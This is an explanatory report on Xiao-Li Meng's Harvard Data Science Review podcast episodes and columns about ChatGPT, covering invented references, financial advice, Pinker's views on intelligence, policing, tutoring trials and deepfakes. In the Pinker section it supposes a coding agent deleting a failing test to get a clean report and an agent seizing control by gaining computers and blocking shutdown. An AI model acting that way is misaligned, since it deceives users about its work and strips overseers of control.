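# Xiao-Li Meng's Harvard Data Science Review Podcast Episodes on ChatGPT and AI

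## The podcast, its hosts and Meng's first use of ChatGPT

The Harvard Data Science Review Podcast is a monthly interview program about how people use and misuse data. Its regular hosts are Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, and Liberty Vittert, a data scientist at Washington University in St. Louis who now goes by Liberty Vittert Capito. The program has covered sleep, tariffs, wine and Formula 1, but artificial intelligence (AI) has come up often since early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Meng also wrote two magazine columns about ChatGPT in 2023, which are useful for learning his own views because he mostly asks the questions on the podcast.

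The podcast belongs to the Harvard Data Science Review (HDSR), a journal Meng founded. It launched on 2 July 2019 as an open-access journal of the Harvard Data Science Initiative, published by MIT Press, according to Harvard University's *Harvard Data Science Review Launches* (2019). Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *New Harvard Data Science Review* describes a plan to combine a research journal, an educational publication and a popular magazine. Meng has been its editor-in-chief since 2018 and is also the Whipple V. N. Jones Professor of Statistics, according to Harvard University's profile page *Xiao-Li Meng*. He studied mathematics at Fudan University in Shanghai, earned his doctorate at Harvard in 1990 and taught at the University of Chicago before returning to Harvard, where he later served as dean of the graduate school. Part of his research is about large data sets that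 mislead. For example, he coauthored a 2021 paper in *Nature* on big surveys that badly overestimated how many Americans had been vaccinated.

Vittert is a professor of the practice of data science at Washington University's business school and HDSR's feature editor. According to Olin Business School's *Liberty Vittert*, she is also the on-air statistician for the channel NewsNation and helps call elections for Decision Desk HQ, a company that reports results.

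Harvard Data Science Review describes each episode as a "case study" in how data can inform or mislead decision-makers. The two hosts usually talk with one or two guests for about half an hour. The ten episodes from January to October 2026 ran between 22 and 44 minutes. Meng was the guest on a listener-question special in August 2023, and in January 2024 he interviewed Vittert together with one of the producers. Between January 2023 and June 2025, Harvard Data Science Review released thirty episodes, including a one-minute holiday greeting. Eleven of the thirty titles mention AI, ChatGPT or deepfakes (realistic synthetic video, audio or images of things that never happened). The Harvard Data Science Initiative's annual report for 2022–23, which includes a letter from Meng, lists over 60,000 downloads for the first 27 or so episodes.

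Each podcast episode has an audio recording and a short description by HDSR, which also printed some of the conversations under the same titles. The descriptions give the theme and the guests but rarely who said what. This report relies on the descriptions for the episodes below, except where it names a printed version.

### What kind of program ChatGPT is

Generative AI produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns it has learned in existing material. In *生成式人工智能的惊人进展引发惊讶和担忧*, a Chinese-language article on the surprise and worry generative AI caused, Mackenzie (2023) contrasts it with AI that translates text or recognizes images. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, is the best-known example of generative AI.

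ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, word fragment), and the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training gets the model to answer requests instead of continuing them. This basic process doesn't look anything up, so when asked for a journal reference, the model can produce plausible authors, a year and page numbers whether or not the article exists. Such inventions are usually called hallucinations, and Meng encountered several.

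### The question in 2021

On 16 September 2021, fourteen months before ChatGPT came out, the podcast released an episode that discussed whether AI had stalled. It was titled "The Future of Artificial Intelligence: Will it be the Terminator or the Jetsons?", after the killer robot of the films and the cartoon family with a robot maid. The guests, Kathleen Walch and Ron Schmelzer, ran Cognilytica, an AI research and advisory firm, and hosted their own podcast, AI Today.

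According to Harvard Data Science Review's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the conversation covered the spread of AI in daily life, from self-driving vehicles to automatic drive-through lanes at Taco Bell. It also covered whether the field had promised too much and delivered too little, and whether an "AI winter", a period in which investment and development cool down, was near. These doubts are about AI falling short, although the Terminator in the title suggests a fear of machines that do too much.

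In the autumn of 2021, Meng and Vittert raised an AI winter, or slump, with their listeners as a real possibility, but a host's question doesn't show that Meng was predicting one. Their guests, Walch and Schmelzer, may well have suggested the subject, since AI winters also came up when they appeared on another podcast, AI with AI (2021). When Walch and Schmelzer interviewed Meng and Vittert in return, for AI Today's *Interview with Harvard Data Science Review (HDSR) Podcast hosts*, the conversation was about how people use or misuse data, which is Meng and Vittert's own field.

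The slump did not come. By 23 February 2023 the podcast had an episode with ChatGPT in its title, a conversation with the finance professor Andrew Lo. Meng had apparently not tried the chatbot yet, since he dates his first attempt to 25 February.

### A fundraising plan and eight maxims

Meng writes a column called The XL-Files for the magazine of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics. In the April/May 2023 issue Meng tells how he came back from a sabbatical needing a fundraising strategy for HDSR. On 25 February he asked ChatGPT for one, in a single line that gave the journal's name and nothing else. (In a later column he puts his first encounter in March, but the dated prompt is probably the better evidence.) The program, then based on the model GPT-3.5, immediately returned eight steps:

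1. Identify potential donors.
2. Make a case for why the journal deserves support.
3. Set levels of giving, with benefits for each.
4. Hold events.
5. Use social media.
6. Apply for grants.
7. Seek corporate sponsors.
8. Encourage donors to put the journal in their wills.

Meng found no million-dollar idea in the list that he did not already know, but the speed impressed him. No human strategist he knew of could have produced such a list in an instant, at any price, and a human employee would have found his one-line instruction too curt to work with. He concluded that the technology would replace some human jobs and do them much better, as calculators had replaced the abacus, and that the only open question was to what extent.

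This list is weak support for that claim, because nearly every line would work just as well for almost any other university magazine. Meng also does not report raising any money with it. The trial shows that ChatGPT could write down the standard advice very quickly, which is of some use to an editor who is short of time. It does not show how well the program would do the harder part of a fundraiser's job, such as knowing which donor to call.

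His second trial is more informative because he knew the material well. He and some colleagues had drafted an article for an astrophysics journal around eight maxims about statistics, each a variation on the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. Meng suspected that the list was too clever, so he took the names off the draft and had the students in his PhD course on teaching and communicating statistics review it as if for the journal. He was delighted with their four reports, which together recommended rejection with a chance to resubmit, mainly because the eight variations lacked the punch of Box's original.

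So Meng asked ChatGPT to condense the eight maxims into four or five. It immediately gave him four, on data, modeling, methods and results. He noticed that it had dropped the seventh maxim, about errors in computation, which he calls critical and often overlooked. The sixth, about which assumptions are easy to check, is also mostly missing, though he does not mention that. He also had ChatGPT turn the list into a poem, which he printed in his next column. The poem leaves out the same two maxims, but it reads smoothly, and a reader who had not seen the original eight could not tell that anything was missing.

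The trial that moved Meng most was accidental. He asked ChatGPT to check the English of a sentence in which he had called a computer-written birthday poem the work of "an artificial heart". ChatGPT corrected a verb and added, unprompted, that the phrase gave the sentence "a unique and interesting touch". Meng writes that it had understood his pun, for all practical purposes, and that a machine had engaged him emotionally. He took the remark as appreciation without any motive, unless he let his cynicism take over. Some cynicism seems fair, because OpenAI tuned ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers, and people like compliments. The remark had some substance, since it connected the heart with heartfelt feeling, but one friendly comment is not enough to show what the program understood.

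Meng ends in a mood of "wonder and worry". He jokes that, as an educator, his job is to produce minds better than his own, so being replaced is "a feature, not a bug". But he does not want to be replaced yet, because almost no one understands the science behind ChatGPT. Without that knowledge, he argues, nobody can rule out serious harm to society. He thinks such harm is unlikely but compares it to a stroke, which most people never have but which still makes sense to take precautions against.

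### Fifteen references

The sequel, "Tenure by GPT-n: Make it or Fake it", appeared that September in the IMS Bulletin (2023). In it, Meng asks what such tools will do to research and tests them on his own publications, where he can check the answers himself.

In March 2023 GPT-3.5 had given him four articles under his name, and all four were fictional. On 20 August he asked both GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4 for some representative articles by Xiao-Li Meng. GPT-3.5 gave five. Four were right, and the fifth was a 1990 paper with Alan Gelfand, with whom Meng has never written anything. GPT-4 was supposed to be the better model. It gave six and got the authors wrong on four. In two of those cases it swapped one of Meng's coauthors for another statistician he knew. In a third it credited Meng and his doctoral adviser, Donald Rubin, with a comparison of software packages that Horton and Lipsitz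 wrote. (Meng dates the real article to 2012. The volume number he gives, 55, belongs to 2001, so the correction needs a small correction of its own.)

Meng's experiment, which he calls playful, ran each model once on one prompt and produced fifteen references in all, counting those from March. It cannot establish that GPT-4 was worse at the task than GPT-3.5, because these programs choose their words partly at random and a second run might have come out differently. It does show that references from either model needed checking, and a single invented article would have been enough to show that. GPT-4's mistakes were arguably harder to catch. Searching for an invented title turns up nothing, which makes people suspicious, but anyone who searches for the software comparison will find a real article and may not check who wrote it.

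Meng explained that the model had not learned from what is absent. The word "software" appears once in Rubin's long list of titles and never in Meng's, so anyone who knows their work would doubt that they wrote a software comparison. To detect such an error, a model would have to learn what authors do *not* write about, and he thought this was beyond GPT-4. He worried most about researchers who use the tool in fields they don't know, where a false reference looks as good as a true one. Unchecked fabrications could then end up in the training data of later models and come to look true through repetition. He also expected the number of academic articles to surge, because few institutions give tenure for a handful of good ones. He hoped quality would keep up but said it might not.

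Elsewhere in the same column, Meng is much more trusting. He cites a study in which GPT-4 sorted news headlines into positive, negative and neutral to predict the next day's stock prices, and he considers it a safe bet that AI will replace many people who do such sorting. He reasons that the model has taken in more text than any group of humans could handle, so it should reflect collective sentiment better than one person's judgment does. This argument is odd because Meng coauthored the vaccine paper, in which the problem was that very large samples were not representative. He grants that the model's version of collective knowledge may be "incomplete or biased", but he does not work out how that would affect his prediction.

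Meng concludes that readers should panic less and make a habit of checking what they are given, because errors, whether accidental or malicious, will spread as AI tools do. He sees the main goal of AI as amplifying human intelligence, not replacing it.

### Would a ban work?

Meng opens the September column by discussing people who wanted to ban ChatGPT outright, an effort he thinks will fail. He writes that humanity has rarely, if ever, resisted the allure of its own inventions, and that a ban works about as well as telling a teenager not to watch an R-rated movie. In his view, the only way to suppress a technology that has caught the public's interest is to introduce a better one. He would rather steer the technology, which requires studying it first.

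His example of such study is a summer reading group on generative AI and statistics, started by his colleague Lucas Janson. It met eleven times between 7 June and 23 August 2023, and students led or co-led most sessions. The group began with how the models work and the existing products, then took up prompts, code, writing and charts, and finished with research problems such as how to calibrate a model's uncertainty. The schedule listed literature search as a "speculative" use, a description that fit Meng's experience with references. Meng joined the session on existing products, partly because he could draw on HDSR's editorial board, then preparing a special issue on generative AI called "Future Shock". He and a PhD student, Ritwik Bhaduri, prepared nearly 50 slides.

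The claim about bans is too sweeping as history, because many countries outlawed human reproductive cloning before anyone had managed it, and those bans have held up well. But Meng was very likely right about a general ban on chatbots in 2023. People needed only a web browser to use ChatGPT, while cloning requires a laboratory, and he limits his point about suppression to technologies that already interest the public.

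That doesn't mean narrower limits fail too. The R rating in his comparison restricts who may see a film and where, without banning it. A cinema that checks ages at the door keeps some teenagers out, even if a parent's warning at home doesn't.

China has tried such a limit for its national college entrance exam, the gaokao. *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (Ding, 2025) reported that the companies behind the country's most popular chatbots switched off some functions in June 2025. According to Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025), Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and ByteDance restricted photo recognition in their chatbots during exam hours from 7 to 10 June, which made it harder to photograph a question and have it solved. ByteDance's Doubao still identified landscape photos but refused exam questions,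 while Moonshot's Kimi rejected every image, according to City News Service's *AI platforms to restrict exam assistance features during gaokao*. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* reported that the platforms planned to block question-solving again for the 2026 exam.

This limit does not depend on the teenager's obedience, because a handful of companies turn off a function for a few hours while the candidates sit in a supervised hall. Some university students lost their tools as well, according to Mothership. None of these reports gives figures for cheating before and after, so the case shows that companies can carry out such a limit and are willing to repeat it, but not whether it caught or deterred anyone. A candidate who got a phone into the hall with a model stored on it could have avoided the limit.

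Meng never argues against rules of this kind, and what he calls "steering" could include them. His argument is stronger again in less controlled settings. Students don't write take-home essays in an exam hall at fixed hours, so a company has no set time to switch anything off, and a teacher who forbids ChatGPT is in roughly the same position as the parent with the R-rated movie.

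## Conversations of 2023 on intelligence, advice and human judgement

### Andrew Lo on financial advice

The guest on 23 February 2023 was Andrew Lo, a finance professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who directs its Laboratory for Financial Engineering. According to Harvard Data Science Review's *From Financial Markets to ChatGPT* (2023), he discussed how machine learning had changed forecasting and whether people can rely on AI for investment advice. The episode description does not include Lo's answers, but he has returned to the question of advice many times since.

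Market prices are unusually hard for AI to forecast. Aaron Brown (2024), writing for an association of risk managers, explains that they are nearly all noise and very close to a random walk, in which past steps don't help to predict the next one. Competition removes predictable patterns. If a program discovers that a certain stock usually rises on Fridays, anyone who knows this buys on Thursday, which pushes up Thursday's price until the Friday gain is gone. Cats, by contrast, don't look different once a program learns to recognize them. Brown writes that earlier kinds of machine learning helped traders decide how to carry out a trade but not which trades to make. The study of news headlines that Meng cited in his September column has the same problem, because the more traders sort the news with GPT-4, the less they can earn from it.

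Lo tells a story that seems to support the opposite view, though it is weak evidence. Around 2024 he asked ChatGPT about the drug company Moderna, and it advised him to sell. He kept the stock, which then plunged, according to InvestmentNews' *MIT's Andrew Lo sees AI ready to run your money* (2025). A coin toss between "keep" and "sell" would have given the same advice half the time.

Most people who seek financial advice, though, want to know how much to save or what they owe in tax, and don't need a forecast. Chatbots are trained on plenty of text about saving and tax. In March 2023 an author interviewed for ThinkAdvisor's *ChatGPT Use Could Spell Disaster for Advisors* (2023) described how their advice can go wrong. A newly married couple wanted tax advice, and the wife had lived in Florida the year before. ChatGPT advised them on filing a Florida state return, but Florida has no state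 income tax. It also gave a wrong answer about the tax on a mobile home that a daughter had received from her parents and sold at a loss. Readers can't spot such errors from the wording, because ChatGPT writes just as smoothly when it is wrong.

A better model makes fewer mistakes like these, but correct statements can still add up to bad advice. A woman of 63 might ask whether to move her savings into a stock fund. Telling her that stocks have earned more than bonds over long periods would be accurate, but it would be poor advice if she needs the money in two years. A good adviser would first ask when she needs it, while a bad one might already know and recommend the fund anyway because it pays a commission. Human advisers were giving fluent advice that didn't serve the client long before AI. They can be held to a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the client's interest ahead of their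 own. Clients can sue an adviser who breaks it, and regulators can end the adviser's career.

Lo's later statements are mostly about this duty. He told an audience at MIT Sloan "yes and no" when asked whether ChatGPT gives good advice and acts in the client's interest, and recommended that users cross-check its answers. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *MIT Economist Andrew W. Lo on Finance, AI, and Human Behavior* (2025), he explained fiduciary responsibility and said that language models could not yet take it on. A month later he predicted that within five years they would be technically capable of making real investment decisions for clients. By June 2026 he was still not ready to delegate. Woods (2026), in *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo*, quotes him asking whether language models "have our back" and answering "no, not yet". According to IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor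 Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice*, he thinks AI already has enough financial knowledge to replace human advisers but lacks a legal obligation to the client.

The legal part may be easier to fix than it sounds. In the United States, companies that run automated portfolios already register as investment advisers and owe their clients this duty, although software does most of the work. The maker of a chatbot could accept the same duty, but clients could then sue it for breaches. A legal duty alone would not get the model to ask the 63-year-old when she needs her money, so Lo's "not yet" probably applies to both the law and the technology.

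Woods cites a TD Bank figure that the share of Americans who report using AI to help manage their personal finances rose from 10% to 55% in a year. That presumably includes a lot of budgeting, which is very different from letting a program trade on its own.

### Steven Pinker on intelligence

In April the hosts talked to Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who writes popular books about language and the mind. The journal published the conversation that October as *The Intelligence and Rationality of AI and Humans* (2023). Meng opens by asking what intelligence is, and Pinker defines it as the ability to use knowledge to attain goals.

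Pinker illustrates this with a comparison by the nineteenth-century psychologist William James. Iron filings move toward a magnet, and Romeo moves toward Juliet. If someone puts a card in front of the magnet, the filings press against it and stay there. If someone builds a wall between the lovers, Romeo climbs it or finds a way round. He keeps his goal and changes his path, which the filings cannot do.

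In a 2022 debate on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Pinker had defined intelligence in nearly the same way, as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". He explained that using information means computing with logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities. He insisted on naming the goal because a basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose.

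The definition gives an awkward result for a 2023 chatbot answering a single prompt. When GPT-3.5 listed four fictional articles under Meng's name, it met no obstacle, because it had no way to check whether the articles existed. It did no better than the filings if its goal was to list real articles, but it did very well if its goal was to produce text that looks like an answer, and it would have done so despite a misspelled name or a question in French. Pinker seems to have held conflicting views. In Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), two months before the episode, he called ChatGPT "an alien intelligence" but also said that it wrote plausible prose without overt goals. By his own definition, something without goals has no intelligence, unless hidden goals count.

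A coding agent of 2026 is an easier case. Suppose a user asks one to fix a shop's program that shows the wrong delivery dates. The agent changes the calculation and runs the tests, and one fails. The error message shows the day and month in the wrong order, so the agent leaves the calculation alone and fixes the code that reads the dates. The failed test was an obstacle, and the agent used knowledge to overcome it. A program that made random edits until the tests passed might eventually succeed, but it wouldn't count as intelligent on Pinker's definition.

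The agent could also get round the wall by deleting the test. That would be clever if its goal were a clean test report, but it wouldn't make the delivery dates correct. Pinker's definition covers how well a system reaches any goal, so an agent can score highly on it and still work against the user. Lo has a similar worry about advisers, who can be very good at reaching goals that are not their clients'.

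Harvard Data Science Review also advertised the episode by asking whether technology can be rational as well as intelligent. Pinker told Nautilus that rationality is "the use of knowledge to attain goals", which is almost word for word his definition of intelligence. Perhaps the difference is between having an ability and using it, since a person who can work out the odds of a lottery may still buy a ticket. By this definition a machine can be rational, but it needs knowledge, and invented references don't count as knowledge. Pinker said in the Gazette that ChatGPT would be more impressive once it "stops making stuff up".

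The journal's other question was whether platforms like ChatGPT would be "running the world anytime soon". Pinker had argued against such fears in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He wrote that being smart is not the same as wanting something, so a very intelligent machine would have no built-in reason to take over. This is a good answer to people who expect machines to develop a lust for power. It is less convincing against the agent that deletes the test, because nobody gave that agent a wish to cheat, and deleting the test was a quick way to finish. An agent with a big enough task could likewise get more done with more computers and with nobody able to switch it off, so it might take control without wanting power for its own sake. Meng left more room for such accidents than Pinker's argument does. In a column about three weeks earlier, he had compared serious harm from AI to a stroke.

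### Is general intelligence a coherent idea?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Pinker thinks the idea is confused. He called general AI "probably an incoherent concept" in Quillette's *Steven Pinker Counter-Enlightenment Convictions Surprisingly Resilient* (2018). *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI (Feb 2023)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes at length a February 2023 answer in which he compared it to a "general machine". A later guest, Stephanie Dick, also had doubts about AGI.

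Pinker argues, roughly, that a machine is always a machine for something. Nobody expects a better dishwasher to dig tunnels. Intelligence, in his view, is likewise a set of algorithms for solving particular problems in particular kinds of worlds. He thinks people miss this partly because of IQ tests, as he explained to the interviewer Joseph Walker in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Differences in scores can lead people to picture intelligence as a substance and to imagine a computer with an enormous amount of it. Pinker adds that we can imagine Superman's X-ray vision without it being possible, and a superintelligence that makes us immortal may be no more realistic. He says we have, and probably always will have, devices that beat humans at some challenges and not at others.

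This argument fails to account for the general machine that already exists. The same computer can play chess, run a payroll and forecast the weather, with no change to its parts. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that one machine, given the right instructions, could carry out any computation that any other such machine could. Commenters on the LessWrong post raised this objection, and the physicist David Deutsch put a related one to Pinker in the conversation with Walker. Deutsch said that a person is a program, not an algorithm for one problem, and Pinker accepted the correction. Humans are also a counterexample to the claim of incoherence. A child learns to read, cook and play chess with one brain, so the idea of an AI with the same range makes sense, though such an AI may be very hard to build.

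Knowing that a computer could run a suitable program, as Turing's result shows, doesn't help anyone write that program, however. Pinker's case is also stronger against a superintelligence that can do anything we imagine, but AGI in the usual sense doesn't require that. Since 2023, general-purpose models have reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and they now write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. These models are still better at some tasks than at others, as Pinker expected, but one model now does so many different jobs that comparing it to a dishwasher explains little.

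### Seema Iyer on refugees

The episode of 25 October turned from AI's possible future to its use by an aid organization. Seema Iyer was senior director of the Hive, the innovation lab of USA for UNHCR, which raises money in the United States for the UN Refugee Agency. USA for UNHCR and the journal had both helped organize a 2021 online symposium on disinformation, vulnerable populations and COVID-19, according to USA for UNHCR's *World Migration & Displacement Symposium*.

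War, persecution and other violence had displaced 108.4 million people by the end of 2022, according to Harvard Data Science Review's *Close to Refuge* (2023). The conversation covered the data that organizations gather on refugees' needs, the difficulties of using that data and what AI might add. The subtitle mentions "Intervention and Prevention", but the description gives only one, more modest example of machine learning, which the Hive uses to improve fundraising. Fundraising models are typically trained on past donations to predict who is likely to give again, so that the charity knows whom to write to, and a wrong prediction wastes a letter.

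Mistakes do far more harm when a model helps decide which families get food or shelter first. A family without a phone or papers may be missing from the data and may also be the one that most needs help. A program that ranks needs only from its records would put that family last or leave it out, while a field worker who visits the camp might find it in an afternoon.

Data also do little about the reasons people flee. One of the organization's staff wrote on the USA for UNHCR website that the number of people fleeing had nearly doubled in six years, and that solutions to the root causes "remain elusive". The data systems are not really at fault, because with a good forecast of where people will go, the organization can get tents there in time, but it still cannot end the war.

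According to the software company 3 Sided Cube, Iyer told its podcast that anyone using new technology and data in aid work should remember the "why", or purpose. This advice is too vague to settle much. The Hive's forum on data and technology is more concrete. USA for UNHCR says it brought together more than 70 people for a day during the week of the UN General Assembly, including refugees, technologists, companies and academics. A refugee can point out, for example, that families from a certain country won't give their real names to anyone with a form, which engineers would be unlikely to learn from the completed forms.

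### Predicting crime

The guests on 30 November were Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at American University, and Virgil Green, the police chief of Golden Valley, Minnesota. The title, "Policing the Predictive Policing", echoes a paper by Ferguson that he had discussed in IEET's *Andrew Ferguson on Predictive Policing* (2017). According to Harvard Data Science Review, the technologies ranged from image analysis on body cameras to license plate trackers that predict who might be involved in drug trafficking. The journal asked whether they were accurate and fair, whether officers were trained to use them and whether the law was keeping up.

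The podcast app Metacast's listing for the Harvard Data Science Review podcast has a different summary, apparently machine-written, that includes more of the answers. It begins with CompStat, a system the New York police introduced in 1994 to map reported crimes and question commanders about them, and then covers automatic video analysis. Data had given the police a quicker picture of where people were reporting crime, but the summary is much more negative about prediction. According to the summary, current systems often fail and perpetuate biases, particularly against marginalized communities.

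A made-up example shows how a plate tracker can be accurate but nearly useless. Suppose 100 of a million drivers traffic drugs, and the tracker flags 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would then flag 9,999 innocent drivers, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged cars would belong to a trafficker. Training matters partly because an officer who has heard only that the system catches 90% of traffickers, and who stops every flagged car, will nearly always stop the wrong person.

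Policing software picks up bias from the records it learns from. Speakers in WHYY's radio report *How does A.I. technology exacerbate inequalities in policing?* point out that an emergency call shows only that somebody called, and that some white people have called the police on Black people who were doing nothing wrong. Arrests are not the same as crimes either. If two neighborhoods had equal amounts of drug dealing but one had twice as many patrols, the police might record 200 offenses there and 100 in the other. A program that learned from these numbers would send two thirds of the patrols to the first neighborhood, where they would again record twice as many offenses, so the forecast would look correct. Ten more years of such data would increase confidence in the forecast without correcting the mistake. The vaccine surveys that Meng studied had a similar problem.

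According to the Metacast summary, the speakers favored a more human-centered approach to preventing crime over relying on technology alone, and identified large gaps in legislation and training. Ferguson has also called for outside scrutiny. On the ABA Journal podcast *The Modern Law Library*, he suggested ways for citizens to influence how the police use data about their community. Citizens can hardly do this if they don't know what the police have bought.

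Putting a human in charge of each patrol or traffic stop is not enough, because human decisions about where to patrol and whom to arrest produced the skewed records. An officer who follows the program's map every day adds very little judgment. People probably have more influence earlier, when a city decides whether to buy the system and which records to feed it. They also have to decide how to use a forecast of burglaries on a certain street, since the city could respond with a patrol car or with better locks and street lamps.

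## Conversations of 2024 to 2026 on schools, elections, work and human life

### Future shock

On 31 May 2024 HDSR released a panel discussion about generative AI as a special episode. Meng had hosted it online the previous December with the three editors of the journal's "Future Shock" issue. The editors were Francine Berman, who directs public interest technology at the University of Massachusetts Amherst; Ralf Herbrich, managing director of the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany; and David Leslie, who directs research on ethics at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain. According to Harvard Data Science Review's *Future Shock* (2024), the panel discussed what generative AI is and what it can and can't do.

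The title comes from a 1970 book by Alvin Toffler about societies that struggle to adapt because change comes too fast. An announcement from UMass Amherst (2023) listed four questions for the panel:

- Was generative AI putting society in danger of such a shock?
- Was its pace putting unsustainable pressure on research, teaching and academic publishing?
- How was its "hasty industrialization" affecting law, politics and the economy?
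- How could policymakers and the public respond quickly to its "far-reaching risks"?

The last two questions rest on the assumptions that companies had moved too fast and that the risks were large, which a panel might well have debated. The second is close to a worry Meng raised in his September 2023 column, about a surge of academic articles. But Meng and the editors sent the invitation together, so the wording isn't necessarily his.

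The episode description doesn't separate the three panelists' answers. Leslie's position is clearer from a policy forum he led in June 2024 for the same special issue. According to Queen Mary University of London, he singled out "dual use", the possibility that people turn generative AI into a weapon, as a problem that needed immediate attention. A model that helps a chemist find a medicine may also help someone find a poison, so a regulator can't remove the danger by approving only useful models. Speakers at the forum called for international cooperation, which makes sense because anyone can copy a published model across a border in minutes. Leslie also wrote about a "governance crisis" in the special issue, and he and Meng wrote an article together under the panel's title, *Future Shock* (Leslie and Meng, 2024).

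The podcast released the discussion more than five months after it took place. In the meantime, OpenAI had shown Sora, a program that makes up to a minute of realistic video from a written description, so anything the panel said in December about what generative AI couldn't do may have been out of date by May. The page for the video by Meng and Berman (2024), *Future Shock*, includes a warning that it reflects AI at the time of the event.

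### Cheaters or better learners?

HDSR's descriptions of most later episodes, including both about schools, don't name the hosts, so they show the topics but not whether Meng took part.

Harvard Data Science Review's episode of 25 April 2024, *ChatGPT in the Classroom: Breeding More Cheaters or Better Learners?*, had two guests: Elizabeth Shulman, who teaches English at a high school near Chicago, and James Zou, who works on biomedical data science and AI at Stanford. The episode is about whether students rely too much on the technology, whether this will affect their critical thinking, and whether ChatGPT's potential as an educational tool can outweigh the risk of cheating.

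Zou had already studied software that detects AI-written text, one possible answer to cheating. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), he and his colleagues ran seven detectors on essays written by people for an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labeled more than half of these essays as AI-written, so a teacher who trusted them would have accused many honest students. The detectors look for predictable wording, and people still learning a language tend to use common words.

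By 30 October 2025 the tone had changed. According to the description in Harvard Data Science Review's *Learning With AI* (2025), Chad Dorsey, head of the educational technology organization Concord Consortium, and Victor Lee of Stanford discussed AI as a "creative learning partner", "the myths around AI-driven 'cheating'", data literacy and equity. The description doesn't identify the myths, but Lee's research suggests one. In *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024), he and his colleagues compared surveys of high school students from before and after ChatGPT's release, and found that about as many reported cheating after it as before.

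This is good evidence against the idea that ChatGPT led honest students to start cheating in its first months, but weaker evidence that nothing changed. Students may not admit to cheating, and a student who used to copy one answer from a friend and now has a chatbot write the whole essay counts as one cheat both times, even though he learns less when the chatbot writes it.

Three randomized trials from 2026 tested whether AI helps students learn, with conflicting results. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that eight weeks of teacher-led work with Google's Gemini tutor raised math scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the middle of a group of 100 to about 60th from the bottom. Oreopoulos and Low, in *One Click Away* (2026), studied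 18 Tennessee middle schools that used the teaching site Khan Academy with an AI tutor. The gains were small and similar to those without the tutor. Liu and colleagues, in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (2026), compared sections of the same courses, taught by 30 instructors at a US university, and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. On the same curve, that would move the middle student down to about 36th from the bottom.

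The Tennessee students seldom used the tutor, so their trial shows that easy access doesn't ensure use, but reveals little about how well the tutor teaches. A teacher led the work in Sierra Leone, which probably helped, although the three trials also differed in country, age, subject and software. Google was also testing its own product. The university result casts the most doubt on the "learning partner" view. Grades may have been lower because students had the tutor do the part of the homework that would have taught them something, but the grades alone can't confirm this.

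None of the trials measured cheating, but they suggest that the 2024 subtitle offered a poor choice, because a student can use a tutor without breaking any rule and still learn less. The equity question from October 2025 also looks harder after the Sierra Leone results. The stronger students gained the most there, which shows that a tutor can raise the average while widening the gap between students.

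### Elections and deepfakes

Steve Simon, who oversees elections as Minnesota's Secretary of State, came on the podcast on 28 June 2024, when election officials were still dealing with claims that the 2020 presidential election was stolen. The questions in Harvard Data Science Review's *AI and Elections* (2024) include how AI would influence the coming vote and whether officials really count every ballot. Meng very likely took part, because the printed version, *AI and Elections* by Simon, Meng and Vittert (2024), lists him as an author.

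A year earlier, in *AI and the Future of our Elections*, Simon (2023) told a Senate committee that AI was a "powerful amplifier of existing threats" to American democracy rather than a threat in itself. Someone who might have printed a leaflet in 2004 to send voters to the wrong polling place can now use AI to write the message in ten languages and have it read aloud in an imitation of a local official's voice.

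Within weeks of the episode, Grok, the chatbot of the social network X, wrongly told users that several states' deadlines for replacing Joe Biden's name with Kamala Harris's on the ballot had already passed. According to *AI-led technology reorients election politics*, on the student journalism site Best of SNO, Simon and other secretaries of state wrote to X and suggested that Grok send people with election questions to the official site vote.gov. X made the change that August. This remedy is simple and sensible, but it works only if the chatbot's owner cooperates.

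Other fakes, such as deepfakes, are deliberate. Lyu (2024), in *DeepFake the menace*, traces the word to late 2017 and explains it as a blend of "deep learning", the training of many-layered neural networks, and "fake media". In rough outline, the program behind an early face swap was trained on many pictures of two people. One part of it learned to reduce any face to a short code for its pose and expression, and two other parts each learned to rebuild one person's face from that code. The maker then fed in a video of the first person but rebuilt the face with the part trained on the second person, who then seemed to smile and talk as the first had.

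Siwei Lyu, who runs a forensics lab at the University at Buffalo, and Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, were guests on the Harvard Data Science Review episode *The Deep Trouble of Deepfake* on 18 June 2025. The episode covered how people make deepfakes from large data sets and how experts find traces of them in the pixels. Lyu's earlier work shows how makers of deepfakes adapt to detection. In 2018, he and his colleagues noticed that people in deepfakes hardly ever blinked, because the programs had learned from photos, most of which show people with their eyes open. Checking for blinks worked until the makers added pictures of closed eyes.

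Farid has therefore also supported remedies that don't depend on spotting a flaw. Another podcast, The CyberWire's *Going Deep on Deepfakes (feat. Hany Farid)*, covered watermarks, platform accountability and C2PA, a standard that lets a camera or editing program attach a signed record of a file's origin and changes. A forger won't attach an accurate record, and a screenshot loses it, so the record is more useful for proving that a real video is real than for exposing a fake. A county could publish signed footage of its ballot count, and a reporter who received an altered copy could compare it with the original.

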